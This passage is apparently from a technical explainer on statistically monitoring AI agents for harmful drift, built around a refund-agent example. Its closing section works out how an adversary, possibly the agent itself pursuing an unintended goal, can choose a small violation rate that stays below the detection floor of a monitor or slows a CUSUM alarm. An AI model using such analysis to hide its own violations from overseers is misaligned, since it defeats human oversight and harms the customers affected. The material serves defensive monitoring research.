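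WATCH weights each past score in the ranking by how much more or less common that kind of input has become. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones estimates the weights. In the December example, each past gift return gets a weight of 4 and every other past request a weight of 2/3. Suppose the judge scores half of all gift returns above 0.5 and almost no other requests that high. Without weights, about 5% of past scores are above 0.5, so a gift return that scores above 0.5 looks unusual. With weights, the share is 20%, the same as in December.

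WATCH runs two martingales in parallel. The first ranks only the inputs, and once its value reaches a set level, WATCH starts to adjust the weights. The second ranks the model's prediction errors. If the second raises an alarm while the first stays low, this suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If both values are high, the inputs have probably moved too far from past data for any weighting to correct.

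The second martingale needs the true outcome of every case to compute the prediction errors, so WATCH can separate the two kinds of change only when labels are available. If an operator used the judge's score in place of the true outcome, WATCH would test whether the judge scores similar requests as it did before, and would not detect the shortened return period.

With labels, the method did what it was designed for. In data from a US survey of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues shifted the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so the shift was harmless. The standard martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. They also tested harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and compared WATCH with methods that track how often a prediction range misses the true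 value. The table gives average delays in observations:

| Dataset | Weighted martingale, 1% lifetime false-alarm limit | Betting test on misses, same limit | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts, run length of 20,000 | Change detector on misses, same run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

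Under the lifetime limit, the martingale was at least three times as fast as the other test. One likely reason is that it uses the size of each error, while the other test uses only whether the range missed. The paper claims a significant advantage for its own detector when the run length is guaranteed instead, but the advantage is clear only for the superconductors.

The guarantee covers a joint null hypothesis that the relation between inputs and outcomes is stable and the estimated weights are right, so a poor estimate of the weights can also cause an alarm. The general theory also requires that the next observation not depend on the order of earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves. Earlier versions of the paper omitted this condition, and a counterexample with three observations showed that it was necessary. The correction did not affect the experiments, but an agent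 whose memory carries the last customer's problem into the next episode would break the condition.

### Learning what to look for in text

The operator of a conformal martingale has to choose the strangeness score in advance, which is hard for transcripts because they can change in many ways. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (October 2026) instead describes a betting method that learns which changes to look for as the stream continues.

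Before each new text arrives, the bettor chooses a "witness function" that gives any text a number between −1 and 1. The bettor expects these numbers to be higher after the change. The return on the bet is the function's value on the new text minus its average over a calibration set of normal texts. If the new text gets 0.8 and the calibration texts average 0.3, the return is 0.5, and a bet of size one half multiplies the money at stake by 1.25. The totals follow the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion.

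The bettor may use every earlier text in the stream to choose the function, but not the calibration texts. Otherwise the bettor could pick a function that happens to have a low average on those texts and make money when nothing had changed. Even then, the calibration average is only an estimate, so the method guarantees its average run length only in the limit of a large calibration set. In the paper's tests on unchanged streams, 30 texts were enough. But with 30 texts, the standard error of the average is 9 percentage points for a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" for half of normal texts, so an operator who depends on a particular run length should check it on unchanged data.

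The paper compares several bettors. One converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, estimates when the change happened, and trains a classifier to separate the texts before and after that point. Another uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The second bettor learned to use a question about ambiance and detected the change faster than every other method except a detector that was given the true difference in advance.

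The researchers also used notes written by an AI scribe in a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, along with the doctors' edits, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the learning bettors detected the update sooner than monitors with a fixed score. The learned questions suggested that doctors restructured the drafts less often after the update and removed less unnecessary text. Many of the rheumatologists also said that the notes had improved. The alarm was correct, but the change it detected was an improvement. The operator could tell because the stream included the doctors' edits, which are a partial label for quality.

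### Predicting errors from the inputs

When no labels arrive, an operator can train a second model to predict which cases the first one gets wrong. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train such a predictor on old labelled data, choose a threshold above which it flags a case, and monitor the share of cases it flags.

Suppose that 2% of the refund agent's episodes are normally harmful and the predictor flags 3% of episodes, of which half are harmful. Harmless episodes with a flag then make up 1.5% of the total. Amoukou and colleagues assume that this share does not rise, on average, during deployment. If the predictor later flags 8% of episodes, at most 1.5 percentage points are harmless, so at least 6.5% of all episodes are harmful. In general,

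harmful share ≥ flagged share now − share flagged but harmless in the old data.

The operator raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound for the left side exceeds an upper bound for the old harmful share by more than a tolerance. The lower confidence bound remains valid however often the operator updates it.

The method relies on this assumption to prevent false alarms. The assumption would fail in December if gift returns resembled errors in the predictor's training data, because the predictor would then flag more harmless episodes. Even when the assumption holds, the method does not prevent missed alarms. After the return period changes, the inputs are the same, so the predictor still flags 3% of episodes and the lower bound does not move. The bound is also slow to respond because it applies to the average since deployment. If the flagged share rises from 3% to 8% after 10,000 episodes,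 the average takes another 2,500 episodes to rise by one percentage point.

The error predictor does not need to be accurate for the test to be useful. In experiments on four public datasets, some groups were missing from the training data and then returned in deployment. The predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the test still caught 83% of the harmful shifts it would have found with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error instead caught 67% of those shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

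Detecting harmful shifts was harder on US census data. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each state on 2014 data and applied it to other states and years up to 2018. The test caught only 48% of the harmful shifts, although they changed who was in the data, which is the kind of change that an error predictor can register. Only 2% of its alarms were false.

Another method uses the model's own confidence as the error predictor. If a model gives a 98% probability of being right for each of 1,000 decisions, the operator expects 20 errors. Solozobov notes that the version in the open-source tool NannyML relies on accurate probabilities. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the probabilities are no longer accurate, and the method usually overestimates performance.

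### A few labels, or late ones

A small random sample of true labels removes the limit, because a reviewer's verdict adds new information about harm. Suppose the verifier flags 2% of 10,000 episodes. Reviewers check a random 500 and find harm in 50, but the verifier flagged only 10 of those. The verifier's rate is 8 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all episodes is 10%. If the verifier is usually right, the correction varies little, and a few labels can give a fairly precise estimate. If it cannot recognise the new problem at all, as with the changed return period, the estimate of that harm has to come entirely from the labels.

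Monitoring reviewers' labels assumes only that the labels are correct and that the operator selects episodes at random with known probabilities, but it is slow. If the agent handles 100 tasks a day and reviewers check 5% of them, a CUSUM on their verdicts needs about 51 labels, or ten days, to detect a rise in the violation rate to 10%. During that time the agent commits about 80 extra violations.

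*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) combines the two sources in a betting test. A cheap judge model scores every item, and an expensive judge, whose scores are provisionally treated as correct, scores a random sample. Li simulated a drop in quality that affected one topic and that the cheap judge could not recognise. A test that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of items. Separate tests for each topic and quality measure detected it on the same budget. They also detected a stronger drop in 72% of runs, at 43% of the cost of having the expensive judge score every item.

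The operator may also raise the sampling rate as evidence builds. The test stays valid because the rate depends only on earlier results. In Li's experiments, this cut the cost to between 21% and 28% but delayed detection.

In some fields, every label arrives, but late. Card holders report fraud after days or weeks, and clinical outcomes can take months or years. Solozobov calls this delay the "blind period". If customers dispute wrong refunds after 30 days, the refund agent completes 3,000 episodes before the first informative label arrives. A CUSUM on these labels would raise its alarm after about 3,050 episodes and 240 extra violations. Checking one episode in 20 promptly is therefore better than labeling every episode a month late.

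Late labels can also bias the estimated harm rate. Because complaints take time to arrive, an episode without one counts as harmless only after the waiting period. If the operator counts last week's episodes without complaints as harmless, recent behaviour looks better than it was. If customers start to complain faster, the estimated harm rate can rise even when the true rate has not changed. Scoring every episode at the same age, for example after 30 days, avoids the first error but adds to the delay. It also assumes that the share of harmed customers who complain within that time stays constant.

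### Probe prompts for a changed model

Drift often occurs because the provider has replaced or altered the model behind the agent. An operator can check for this by sending the same test prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. This requires only stored answers from the old model, whereas the audit by Richter and colleagues requires the old model itself. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose prompts whose answers change even when the model has changed very little.

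At a temperature near zero, a model picks the token with the highest score. A slight change to the model's weights doesn't affect the output when one token leads clearly, but almost any change will break a tie between the top two. Chauvin and colleagues call prompts with such ties border inputs. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change becomes undetectable for ordinary prompts and grows without limit for border inputs. Rounding and small variations in how servers run the model make exact ties common in practice, though they would otherwise be almost impossible.

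To find border inputs, the operator sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. The operator then samples each border input 50 times for reference, and later sends a few of them again. In tests on nine open models, five prompts with three samples each gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one in about 90% of pairs. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that uses only the model's output reached 88% and would cost $67 a year.

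Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, a redirect from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The evidence for the other changes is mainly the test itself.

The individual checks are not a sequential test. With two equally likely tokens, three samples agree by chance 25% of the time, so an operator who checked one prompt hourly and treated every agreement as a change would have about 2,200 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues averaged several prompts and, for the live endpoints, required a difference to last at least four days. The operator could also bet on agreement. If agreement has a 25% chance normally and a 90% chance after a change, each agreement multiplies the balance by 3.6, and three in a row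 are enough to pass 20.

Probe prompts test whether the model has changed, so they are relevant to harm only if we assume that a changed model is a risk. They flag harmless updates as readily as damaging ones, and they also flag some changes in the provider's hardware or software. They cannot detect a new return policy, a broken tool or a corrupted memory, because none of these changes the model.

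### When the judge changes

The verifier is often a language model too, and its provider can update it without notice. Suppose a new version of the verifier is stricter and flags 10% of the refund agent's episodes instead of 2%. The CUSUM raises an alarm although the agent has not changed, and the operator might roll back the agent unnecessarily. An operator who has learned to blame the verifier for alarms might ignore a real fault in the agent.

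Li separates the two causes with known-answer items. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items, and the operator records how much the judge's scores differ from the human labels. During monitoring, the current judge regularly rescores a random item from the set. Changes in the agent cannot affect these old items, so if the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge has changed. A second betting test checks for shifts in either direction.

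The two tests produce one verdict. If only the main test raises an alarm, the verdict is that the system has changed. If the known-answer test raises an alarm before the main test does, or within a "guard window" afterwards, the verdict is that the judge has changed. The window is needed because a stricter judge pushes both tests towards an alarm, and the main test may raise its alarm first. Waiting delays a verdict that the system has changed, but it cannot increase the chance of wrongly concluding that the judge has changed, because the known-answer test limits that chance for the whole deployment.

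Li tested this on 1,498 assistant responses and 1,498 summaries, in streams of 1,200 items with a change at item 300. Each setting had 60 runs. Two of the changes to the judge were real: a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, and a stricter scoring prompt. With 200 known-answer items and a re-check at every fifth position, the test found the switch in all 60 runs on the responses and in 50 on the summaries. With 50 items and a re-check at every twentieth position, it found the switch in only four runs on the responses and four on the summaries. The method never attributed the switch to the system in these runs, but a more lenient judge raises scores, and the main test detects only falling scores.

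The stricter prompt was a better test of attribution because it lowered the scores. In half of the 120 runs on responses, the system also got worse. The method wrongly returned "system" in 29 runs with a guard window of 50 items and in 10 with a window of 300. On the summaries, where the prompt shifted the scores further, the errors fell from five to none.

When the judge and the system both change, the verdict is "judge" by design, and Li counts this as correct. The operator therefore still has to recalibrate the judge and rescore the recent episodes before concluding that the agent is fine.

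Li also gave the same known-answer scores to two standard detectors. The rolling z-test compares the recent average gap with the original one at a 5% level after every new score. Page–Hinkley is a relative of Page's CUSUM, and Li set its threshold on 60 streams without a change so that about 10% would raise a false alarm. In the table, the first figure is for responses and the second for summaries:

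| Detector | False alarms, no change | New judge version detected | Stricter prompt detected | Simulated shift detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting e-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The z-test repeats a 5% test hundreds of times, so it raised false alarms in three out of four healthy streams. It was the fastest detector, with a median delay of 138 items for the stricter prompt on responses, compared with 370 for the e-process and 530 for Page–Hinkley, but its frequent false alarms make any one alarm weak evidence of a change. In 16 of the 60 runs on responses, it raised the alarm before the change, which accounts for all of its misses.

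The comparison with Page–Hinkley is less decisive. Such detectors subtract an allowance from each deviation, so one tuned to a larger shift will be slow to detect the small shift from the new judge version. Li also tested only changes that came early in the stream, and Liu and colleagues found that a single running bet can become much slower to detect a change after a long normal period.

Known-answer items go out of date. When the return period changes, the old human labels still reflect the old rule. If the operator updates the judge's instructions, the judge's correct new scores will disagree with those labels, and the test will wrongly report that the judge is faulty. People then have to label the items again. Because Li pools the items over all topics, the test is also less likely to detect a judge that has changed on only one topic.

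### Outcomes that interventions hide

Even with perfect reviewers, a monitor that stops runs distorts the observed failure rate, because a stopped run has no outcome. A reviewer who corrects a refund also distorts it, because the final outcome then reflects the reviewer's work.

The monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate and 50% power, applied to 1,000 runs of an agent that fails in 10% of them, stops 50 failing runs and 45 good ones. Of the 905 runs that finish, 50 fail, so the operator observes a failure rate of 5.5%. If the agent later fails in 15% of runs, but its failures are more blatant and the monitor stops 70% of them, about 853 runs finish and 45 of those fail. The observed failure rate falls slightly, to 5.3%, even though the agent's true failure rate has risen by half.

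Without further assumptions, the finished runs only give a range for the failure rate. In the first case, between 50 and 145 of the 1,000 runs would have failed, depending on how many of the 95 stopped runs were bad, so the true rate is between 5% and 14.5%. More runs of the same kind would not narrow the range, because the outcomes of the stopped runs would still be unknown.

The random sample of flagged runs that an operator needs for recalibration also solves this problem. If 10% of flagged runs finish, each failure among them counts ten times. On average, five of these runs fail, which gives the correct estimate of 50 + 10 × 5 = 100 failures. The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 21 failures. The bets in a sequential test also have to be smaller, because an outcome that counts ten times could otherwise make the balance negative. For this reason, Li limits bet size according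 to the sampling rate.

The sample also lets through about five failures per 1,000 runs that the monitor would have stopped. This may be acceptable for a small refund. For an irreversible payment, the operator can instead let the run finish in a sandbox or ask a reviewer what would have happened. Both give a label without the harm, but the label is right only if the real customer and tools would have behaved as the sandbox simulated or the reviewer assumed.

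## Fixed and moving baselines

In the running example, the refund agent's normal violation rate has always been 2%, but real agents are rarely that stable. An agent with a memory may handle a request differently in its sixth month than in its first, and its customers, tools and policies change too. The operator has to decide which past behaviour to compare with today's. Comparing with the first month can set off an alarm even when the agent has improved, while comparing with last month may miss a decline that takes a year.

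### The Shewhart chart

The control chart, a simpler tool than CUSUM, makes this choice easy to see. Walter Shewhart developed it at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. As IEEE's *Control charts* describes it, the chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at the process average and limits three standard deviations above and below. In general, the operator raises an alarm when the new value falls outside

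mean ± k × standard deviation,

where k sets the sensitivity. For normally distributed data and k = 3, NIST gives the chance of a value outside the limits as 0.27%, which corresponds to an average run length of about 370 observations.

Suppose the operator of the refund agent plots the number of violations in each day's 100 tasks. At a 2% violation rate, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.4. The upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is 6.2, so seven or more violations set off an alarm. The exact binomial probability of a false alarm is 0.4% a day, which works out to about one every eight months. If the violation rate rises to 10%, the chance of an alarm on the first full day is 88%.

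The chart tests each day separately, whereas a CUSUM adds up evidence across days. Ten days in a row with five violations each would stay inside the limits, even though the average would have more than doubled. Open Oregon's *12.1 Introduction to Control Charts* warns that a process can be out of control even when every point is inside the limits, if the points form a pattern.

### How a moving baseline lags

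The operator has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from past data. A fixed baseline uses one reference period, such as the first month, and keeps the same limits from then on. A moving baseline uses the previous w observations and recalculates the limits at every step.

A moving baseline follows a steady trend at a constant distance. If the monitored value rises by s at every step, the previous w values lie s, 2s, and so on up to ws below the new one. Their mean therefore lies

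s(1 + 2 + … + w)/w = s(w + 1)/2

below it. Suppose the refund agent's memory slowly fills with misread policies and its violation rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a day. With a 30-day window, the centre line lags by 0.02 × 31/2 = 0.31 points. After 200 days the true rate is 6%, the centre line is at 5.69%, and the agent has committed about 400 more violations than normal.

The table gives the chance of an alarm on a single day, ignoring errors in the estimated limits:

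| Situation | Fixed baseline | 30-day moving baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rate still 2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| First day after a jump to 10% | 88% | 88% |
| More than 30 days after the jump, with no repair | 88% | 0.2% |
| Day 200 of the slow rise, with the rate at 6% | 39% | 0.7% |

With the fixed baseline, the operator has about an even chance of an alarm within the first 50 days of the slow rise, before the rate passes 3%. Measured against the moving baseline, day 200 is almost indistinguishable from any other day.

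A moving baseline detects steep trends little better than shallow ones, because a steeper trend spreads out the values in the window more and so widens the limits. Without noise, the newest value in a long window is about 1.7 standard deviations above the window's mean, whatever the slope. With normally distributed noise, the chance of an alarm is at most about 0.7% per observation once the whole window lies inside the trend, compared with 0.27% when there is no trend. A steep trend is therefore most likely to set off an alarm near its start, while the window still contains values from before the trend began.

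### A population of agents that learn

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, applied both baselines to groups of agents that learn from one another. They first reduce the answers of the whole group to one number at each time:

1. The monitor puts the same questions to every agent and converts each answer into an embedding.
2. The monitor measures how far each agent's answers at each time are from every other agent's answers, and from its own at other times.
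3. A scaling method gives each agent at each time a position on a line, so that the distances between positions match the measured differences as closely as possible.
4. The monitor compares the group's positions at every pair of times and uses these differences to place the times themselves on a second line. The control chart tracks the position of each time on this line.

The resulting number measures how similar the group's behaviour is at different times, but not whether the answers are right. The method as tested calculates all positions together, so later answers can affect earlier positions. For live use, the operator would have to fix the scale with a reference period. Helm and colleagues discuss this but did not test it.

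The simulated population had five agents, all running GPT-4o mini, each with its own database of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had constant answers. The other ten were like questions about the weather or a share price, and each correct answer had a 4% chance of changing at every step. Each agent began with ten answers that no other agent had, eight constant and two changing, and could learn the rest only by asking.

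Helm and colleagues compared agents with two kinds of memory. Agents that kept their first answer to each question soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent answers did much better, but they kept moving on the control chart while the less accurate agents settled at a fixed point. An operator who took stability as a sign of health would therefore have preferred the agents with outdated knowledge.

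When the baseline was fixed at steps 100 to 300, the learning agents drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although nothing was wrong. They stayed mostly within the limits when a moving baseline of the previous 200 steps was used instead.

The researchers then had one agent spread a false answer to the others. When the spread began abruptly, the moving chart raised several alarms in a row. When it began gradually, the chart's limits moved with the group and the chart raised few alarms, even though the other agents' accuracy ended up lower than after the abrupt start. The researchers repeated each case 100 times, using a simple rule for looking up answers instead of the language model to save money. In these repetitions, slower harm led to fewer alarms at every sensitivity tested.

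Results varied more in simulations with up to 100,000 agents. In some networks, the false answer reached more than half of the other agents, yet the alarm rate was no higher than in matched networks without the false answer, though these comparisons rest on very few alarms. In others, it reached every agent, and the chart raised 1.4 to 1.8 times as many alarms as in the matched networks. An operator would struggle to use such an increase, because a real deployment has no matched network to compare against.

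### The proof and the conjecture

Helm and colleagues prove that a moving chart can detect a sudden, lasting shift only for w observations. After that, every value in the window contains the same shift as the new value, so subtracting the window's mean removes it. If the refund agent's rate jumps from 2% to 10%, the centre line of a 30-day window reaches 6% after 15 days, when half of the shift is still visible, and 10% after 30 days, when none is. If the alarms stop after a month, that is therefore not evidence that anyone has fixed the fault.

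A CUSUM has the same weakness if the operator keeps re-estimating its baseline from a window of recent data. It can add up small deviations while the shift enters the window, but the deviations stop adding evidence once the window contains only data from after the shift.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, harm of a limited size can build up so gradually that the moving chart's alarm rate stays as close to normal as one likes. One condition is that the normal values are independent and have the same distribution throughout, but a system that met it would not need a moving baseline. They acknowledge that their own simulation does not meet this condition.

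They use these results to derive a trade-off between learning and security. A moving baseline fails to detect slow harm, and a fixed one raises false alarms after a large but legitimate change. The proof covers only these two failures and does not show that a moving baseline tolerates every legitimate change. A sudden legitimate change would still trigger a false alarm. The proof also overstates the chance that a fixed baseline raises a false alarm. For a shift just beyond the limit, the chance is about one half per observation, not close to 1, although repeated observations soon make an alarm almost certain.

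The claim that every possible monitor faces this trade-off is a conjecture. Part of it follows from the earlier argument about drift without labels. If harmful drift and harmless learning produce the same scores, no test of those scores can separate them. Whether a monitor could separate them with richer data, such as tool calls and changes to memory, remains open. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist.

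Where correct answers are available, the operator can avoid this problem by setting a fixed limit on accuracy. Agents that learn need to change their answers to remain accurate, so this limit does not penalise learning the way a fixed limit on similarity does. For the refund agent, the operator keeps the 2% limit fixed but gives the verifier the current policy, so the agent's behaviour can change as the policy does.

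### Thresholds that tune themselves

Some monitors adjust the alarm threshold instead of the baseline. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (MAS stands for multi-agent systems), uses a CUSUM whose threshold h changes after every step:

h ← h + η × (alarm − α).

Here "alarm" is 1 if the step raised an alarm and 0 if not, α is the target alarm frequency, and η is a step size that shrinks over time. With α at 5%, a step with an alarm raises the threshold by 0.95η and a step without one lowers it by 0.05η. These changes cancel out when one step in 20 raises an alarm.

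Alqithami proves that the long-run alarm frequency approaches the target α if nothing has changed. The formula printed with the theorem has the wrong sign and would raise the threshold after steps without an alarm, but the algorithm has the correct sign. If a healthy agent causes few alarms, the algorithm lowers the threshold until the alarm frequency rises to α, so the target is a quota as well as a limit. With one step per task and 100 tasks a day, a 5% target means five alarms a day.

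After a real change, the same rule gradually hides the fault. Suppose a lasting fault raises the CUSUM by 0.2 per step on average. With a threshold of h, an alarm comes about every 5h steps, so the threshold adjusts until it settles at 4, where alarms come every 20 steps. If the fault were twice as severe and raised the CUSUM by 0.4 per step, the threshold would settle at 8, and alarms would still come every 20 steps. In the long run, an operator can't tell from the number of alarms whether there is a fault or how severe it is.

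The threshold adapts slowly because the step size at step t is t to the power −0.6. If half of all steps raised an alarm, the threshold would need about 140 steps to rise by 1 after a change at step 1,000, and about 560 after a change at step 10,000. A fault that starts late therefore causes frequent alarms for a while. However, the threshold is meant to adapt to harmless changes, and it adapts to those just as slowly.

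Alqithami tested the method in a larger system that penalises or restricts the agents it identifies as the cause of an alarm. If these measures fix the fault quickly, the threshold has little time to adapt to it. In two simulated games, one about sharing a resource and one about contributing to a common fund, the system detected misbehaving agents after a median of 71 steps. The experiments did not compare the self-tuning threshold with a fixed one, so they do not show how much self-tuning helped. An operator could keep the threshold from adapting to real faults by raising it only after alarms that a reviewer has judged false, but this requires someone to review the alarms.

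### Keeping a frozen reference

The simplest remedy is to run a fixed baseline beside the moving one. The moving chart is used to detect sudden changes, and the fixed chart to measure the agent's total drift. Suppose the operator knowingly accepts a 4% violation rate during a busy season. The fixed chart would raise an alarm on about one day in ten and soon become a nuisance. Once its window had filled with days at 4%, the moving chart would still have a 55% chance of catching a jump to 10% on the first day.

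If only the fixed chart raises an alarm, the likely cause is slow change, and a person has to decide whether it is acceptable. Using both charts therefore helps the operator know when to look, but it does not remove the trade-off. Helm and colleagues tested the two baselines only separately. They suggest combining a moving chart with a CUSUM that also has a moving reference, but they did not test this either, and both parts would eventually absorb a lasting shift.

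### A tolerated total departure

An operator can reduce alarms over harmless change by stating in advance how much total change is acceptable. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, writes the null hypothesis as

|μ(t) − g| ≤ Δ at every time t,

where μ(t) is the model's quality at time t, g is the baseline and Δ is the tolerated departure. The method estimates a smooth curve through the noisy quality scores and raises an alarm when the curve is further from g than Δ plus a margin for error. The margin takes into account that successive scores may depend on one another. Over a monitoring period of fixed length, the chance of any false alarm is at most α when there are enough data.

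With a baseline of 2% and a tolerance of 2 points, the null hypothesis is that the refund agent's rate is at most 4%. In the slow rise, the rate passes 4% after 100 days, and the evidence against the null then grows as the rate keeps rising. The speed of the change no longer matters because the baseline is fixed.

Heinrichs tested the method on simulated quality curves, with 1,000 runs for each. When quality was constant and the tolerance was zero, one version raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs, while a repeated t-test without correction did so in about 80%. In experiments with small classifiers, a t-test with a stricter threshold at each check did about as well as the method. None of the experiments involved language-model agents. The method's guarantee holds only if the end date is known.

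For a deployment without an end date, the operator can build the same tolerance into a betting test by changing the null hypothesis from "at most 2%" to "at most 4%". The bet on 10% then multiplies the balance by 2.5 for a violation and by 0.9375 for an episode without one. This change slows detection: by the first-order formula, detecting a 10% rate takes about 89 episodes instead of 36.

### Approving a new baseline

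A frozen baseline becomes useless when the operator changes the agent on purpose. A new model may write longer messages and call different tools, and comparing it with the old one would keep setting off alarms. The operator can instead test the agent after each known update and, if it passes, approve a new baseline.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for testing updates. The operator writes a "production contract" with measurable requirements, groups test prompts by the kind of risk they cover, and blocks an update if any group misses its threshold. The paper's example is a programming assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format all of its structured output correctly and commit no security violations. Separate thresholds prevent a gain in one group from hiding a loss in another. A natural extension is to reset the monitor's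 baseline after an update passes.

The evidence for it is preliminary. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models and checked much of the output by hand. Results varied a good deal between models on tasks with structured output but were stable on database and authentication tasks. One database function passed every test one day and failed one of them the next, which they take as a sign of a silent update. The failure could also have been chance, since their results varied between runs of the same prompt. They chose their thresholds by intuition and list calibration as an open problem.

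The number of tests matters for any such gate. If an agent completes 25 independent tests without a violation, the operator can be 95% confident only that its violation rate is below about 11%. By the same calculation as for the calibration runs, the operator would need 149 clean tests to show that the rate is below 2%.

Repeated approval can also let the baseline drift. If each update may add 2 percentage points to the last approved rate, four approvals can take the refund agent from 2% to 10% without breaking the rule. The operator should also compare each new version with the original limit, and raise that limit only by a separate decision.

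Re-approval works only for updates that the operator knows about. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025 that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to its interface, including a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests. Probe prompts can reveal some silent changes, and the operator can then run a new round of tests. When an agent's memory changes a little with every task, there is no distinct update to trigger a review, so the operator has to schedule reviews by date or by number of episodes.

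Each approval also makes the monitor's baseline less certain for a time. In the first 300 episodes after an update, an agent with a 2% violation rate commits six violations on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. An operator who sets the new baseline from those episodes alone could easily take 1% or 3% as normal. Until more data arrive, it is safer to keep the old limit on violations and reset baselines only for measures the update was meant to change, such as message length or tool choice.

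## Limits against an adversary

Unlike a broken tool or an outdated memory, an adversary can choose its violation rate to evade the monitor. The adversary may be an outsider who influences what the agent reads, or the agent itself if it pursues a goal the operator did not intend. A cautious operator assumes the adversary knows the null hypothesis, the statistic and the threshold, and chooses the abnormal behaviour accordingly.

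The limit on false alarms still holds when there is an adversary, unless the adversary can alter a normal agent's scores. Its proof assumes only that a normal agent's chance of a violation never exceeds 2%, so it doesn't depend on how an adversary would behave. But if customers send harmless requests that the verifier mistakes for violations, the reported rate can rise above 2%, and the monitor may raise an alarm although the agent is fine.

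Guarantees on detection delay do not hold against an adversary. The CUSUM with its threshold at log 100 detects a bad agent in 51 episodes on average if the violation rate rises to 10%, but an adversary has no reason to choose that rate.

### The square-root floor

Some harm escapes every monitor, because a small enough excess looks like chance. Suppose the normal violation rate is p and the adversary raises it to p + d. The average evidence per episode, for an operator who knows d, is

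(p + d) log((p + d)/p) + (1 − p − d) log((1 − p − d)/(1 − p)).

For small d, the terms in d cancel and leave d²/(2p(1 − p)), the same expression that governs the delay in detecting a worse inference provider. Over n episodes, the total evidence is about

n d² / (2p(1 − p)).

The number of extra violations is nd. If the adversary keeps the total evidence at one unit, then d is √(2p(1 − p)/n), and the number of extra violations is

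√(2p(1 − p)n).

If p is 2% and n is 10,000, this is √392, or about 20 violations on top of the 200 that a normal agent would commit on average. The normal count has a standard deviation of 14, so an excess of 20 is not unusual.

Detection is still possible with one unit of evidence. The best test for this case counts the violations after all 10,000 episodes and raises an alarm if there are 224 or more, which keeps the false-alarm rate just under 5%. It detects 20 extra violations about 40% of the time, compared with about 17% for 10 extra and 86% for 40 extra. A sequential test that stops within the same 10,000 episodes cannot do better at the same false-alarm rate, because it uses no more data.

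The floor rises with the square root of n, so ten times as many extra violations can go undetected in a deployment 100 times as long. The undetectable rate therefore falls with longer monitoring, from about 0.6 percentage points over 1,000 episodes to 0.06 points over 100,000. A lower normal rate also reduces the floor. If the refund agent normally violated policy in only 0.2% of episodes, the floor over 10,000 episodes would fall from 20 extra violations to about six.

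Research on covert communication, in which a sender hides the fact that a transmission is taking place, found the same law. According to *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020), the sender can pass a number of bits proportional to √n over n uses of a noisy channel while the listener's probabilities of a false alarm and a miss still add up to nearly 1. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, note that the law also appears in steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary files, and that it may fail if the listener is uncertain about the noise. An operator who doesn't know the agent's normal rate is in a similar position. If any rate between 1.5% and 2.5% counts as normal, an adversary can move the agent from the bottom of that range to the top and add 100 violations per 10,000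 episodes while staying within the null hypothesis.

### CUSUM against a chosen change

Lorden's formula for the delay, log γ / D, treats D, the evidence per observation, as fixed while the average run length γ grows. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an adversary who knows γ and chooses a smaller change when γ is larger. For small changes, they prove that a CUSUM with threshold b has

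ARL ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1)/D₀ and delay ≈ (e⁻ᵇ + b − 1)/D₁,

where D₀ is the average loss of evidence per observation before the change and D₁ is the average gain after it. If the adversary shrinks the change so that γD₀ stays constant, the operator's threshold stays constant too, and the delay grows in proportion to γ instead of log γ. The proofs require overshoot to vanish as the change gets smaller, which it does for yes-or-no scores.

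In the running example, these formulas give the following figures for an ARL of 10,000 episodes. Each row is generous to the operator, because it assumes a CUSUM designed for exactly the rate that the adversary chose:

| New violation rate | Average delay | Extra violations before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 episodes | 5 |
| 4% | 410 | 8 |
| 3% | 990 | 10 |
| 2.5% | 2,150 | 11 |
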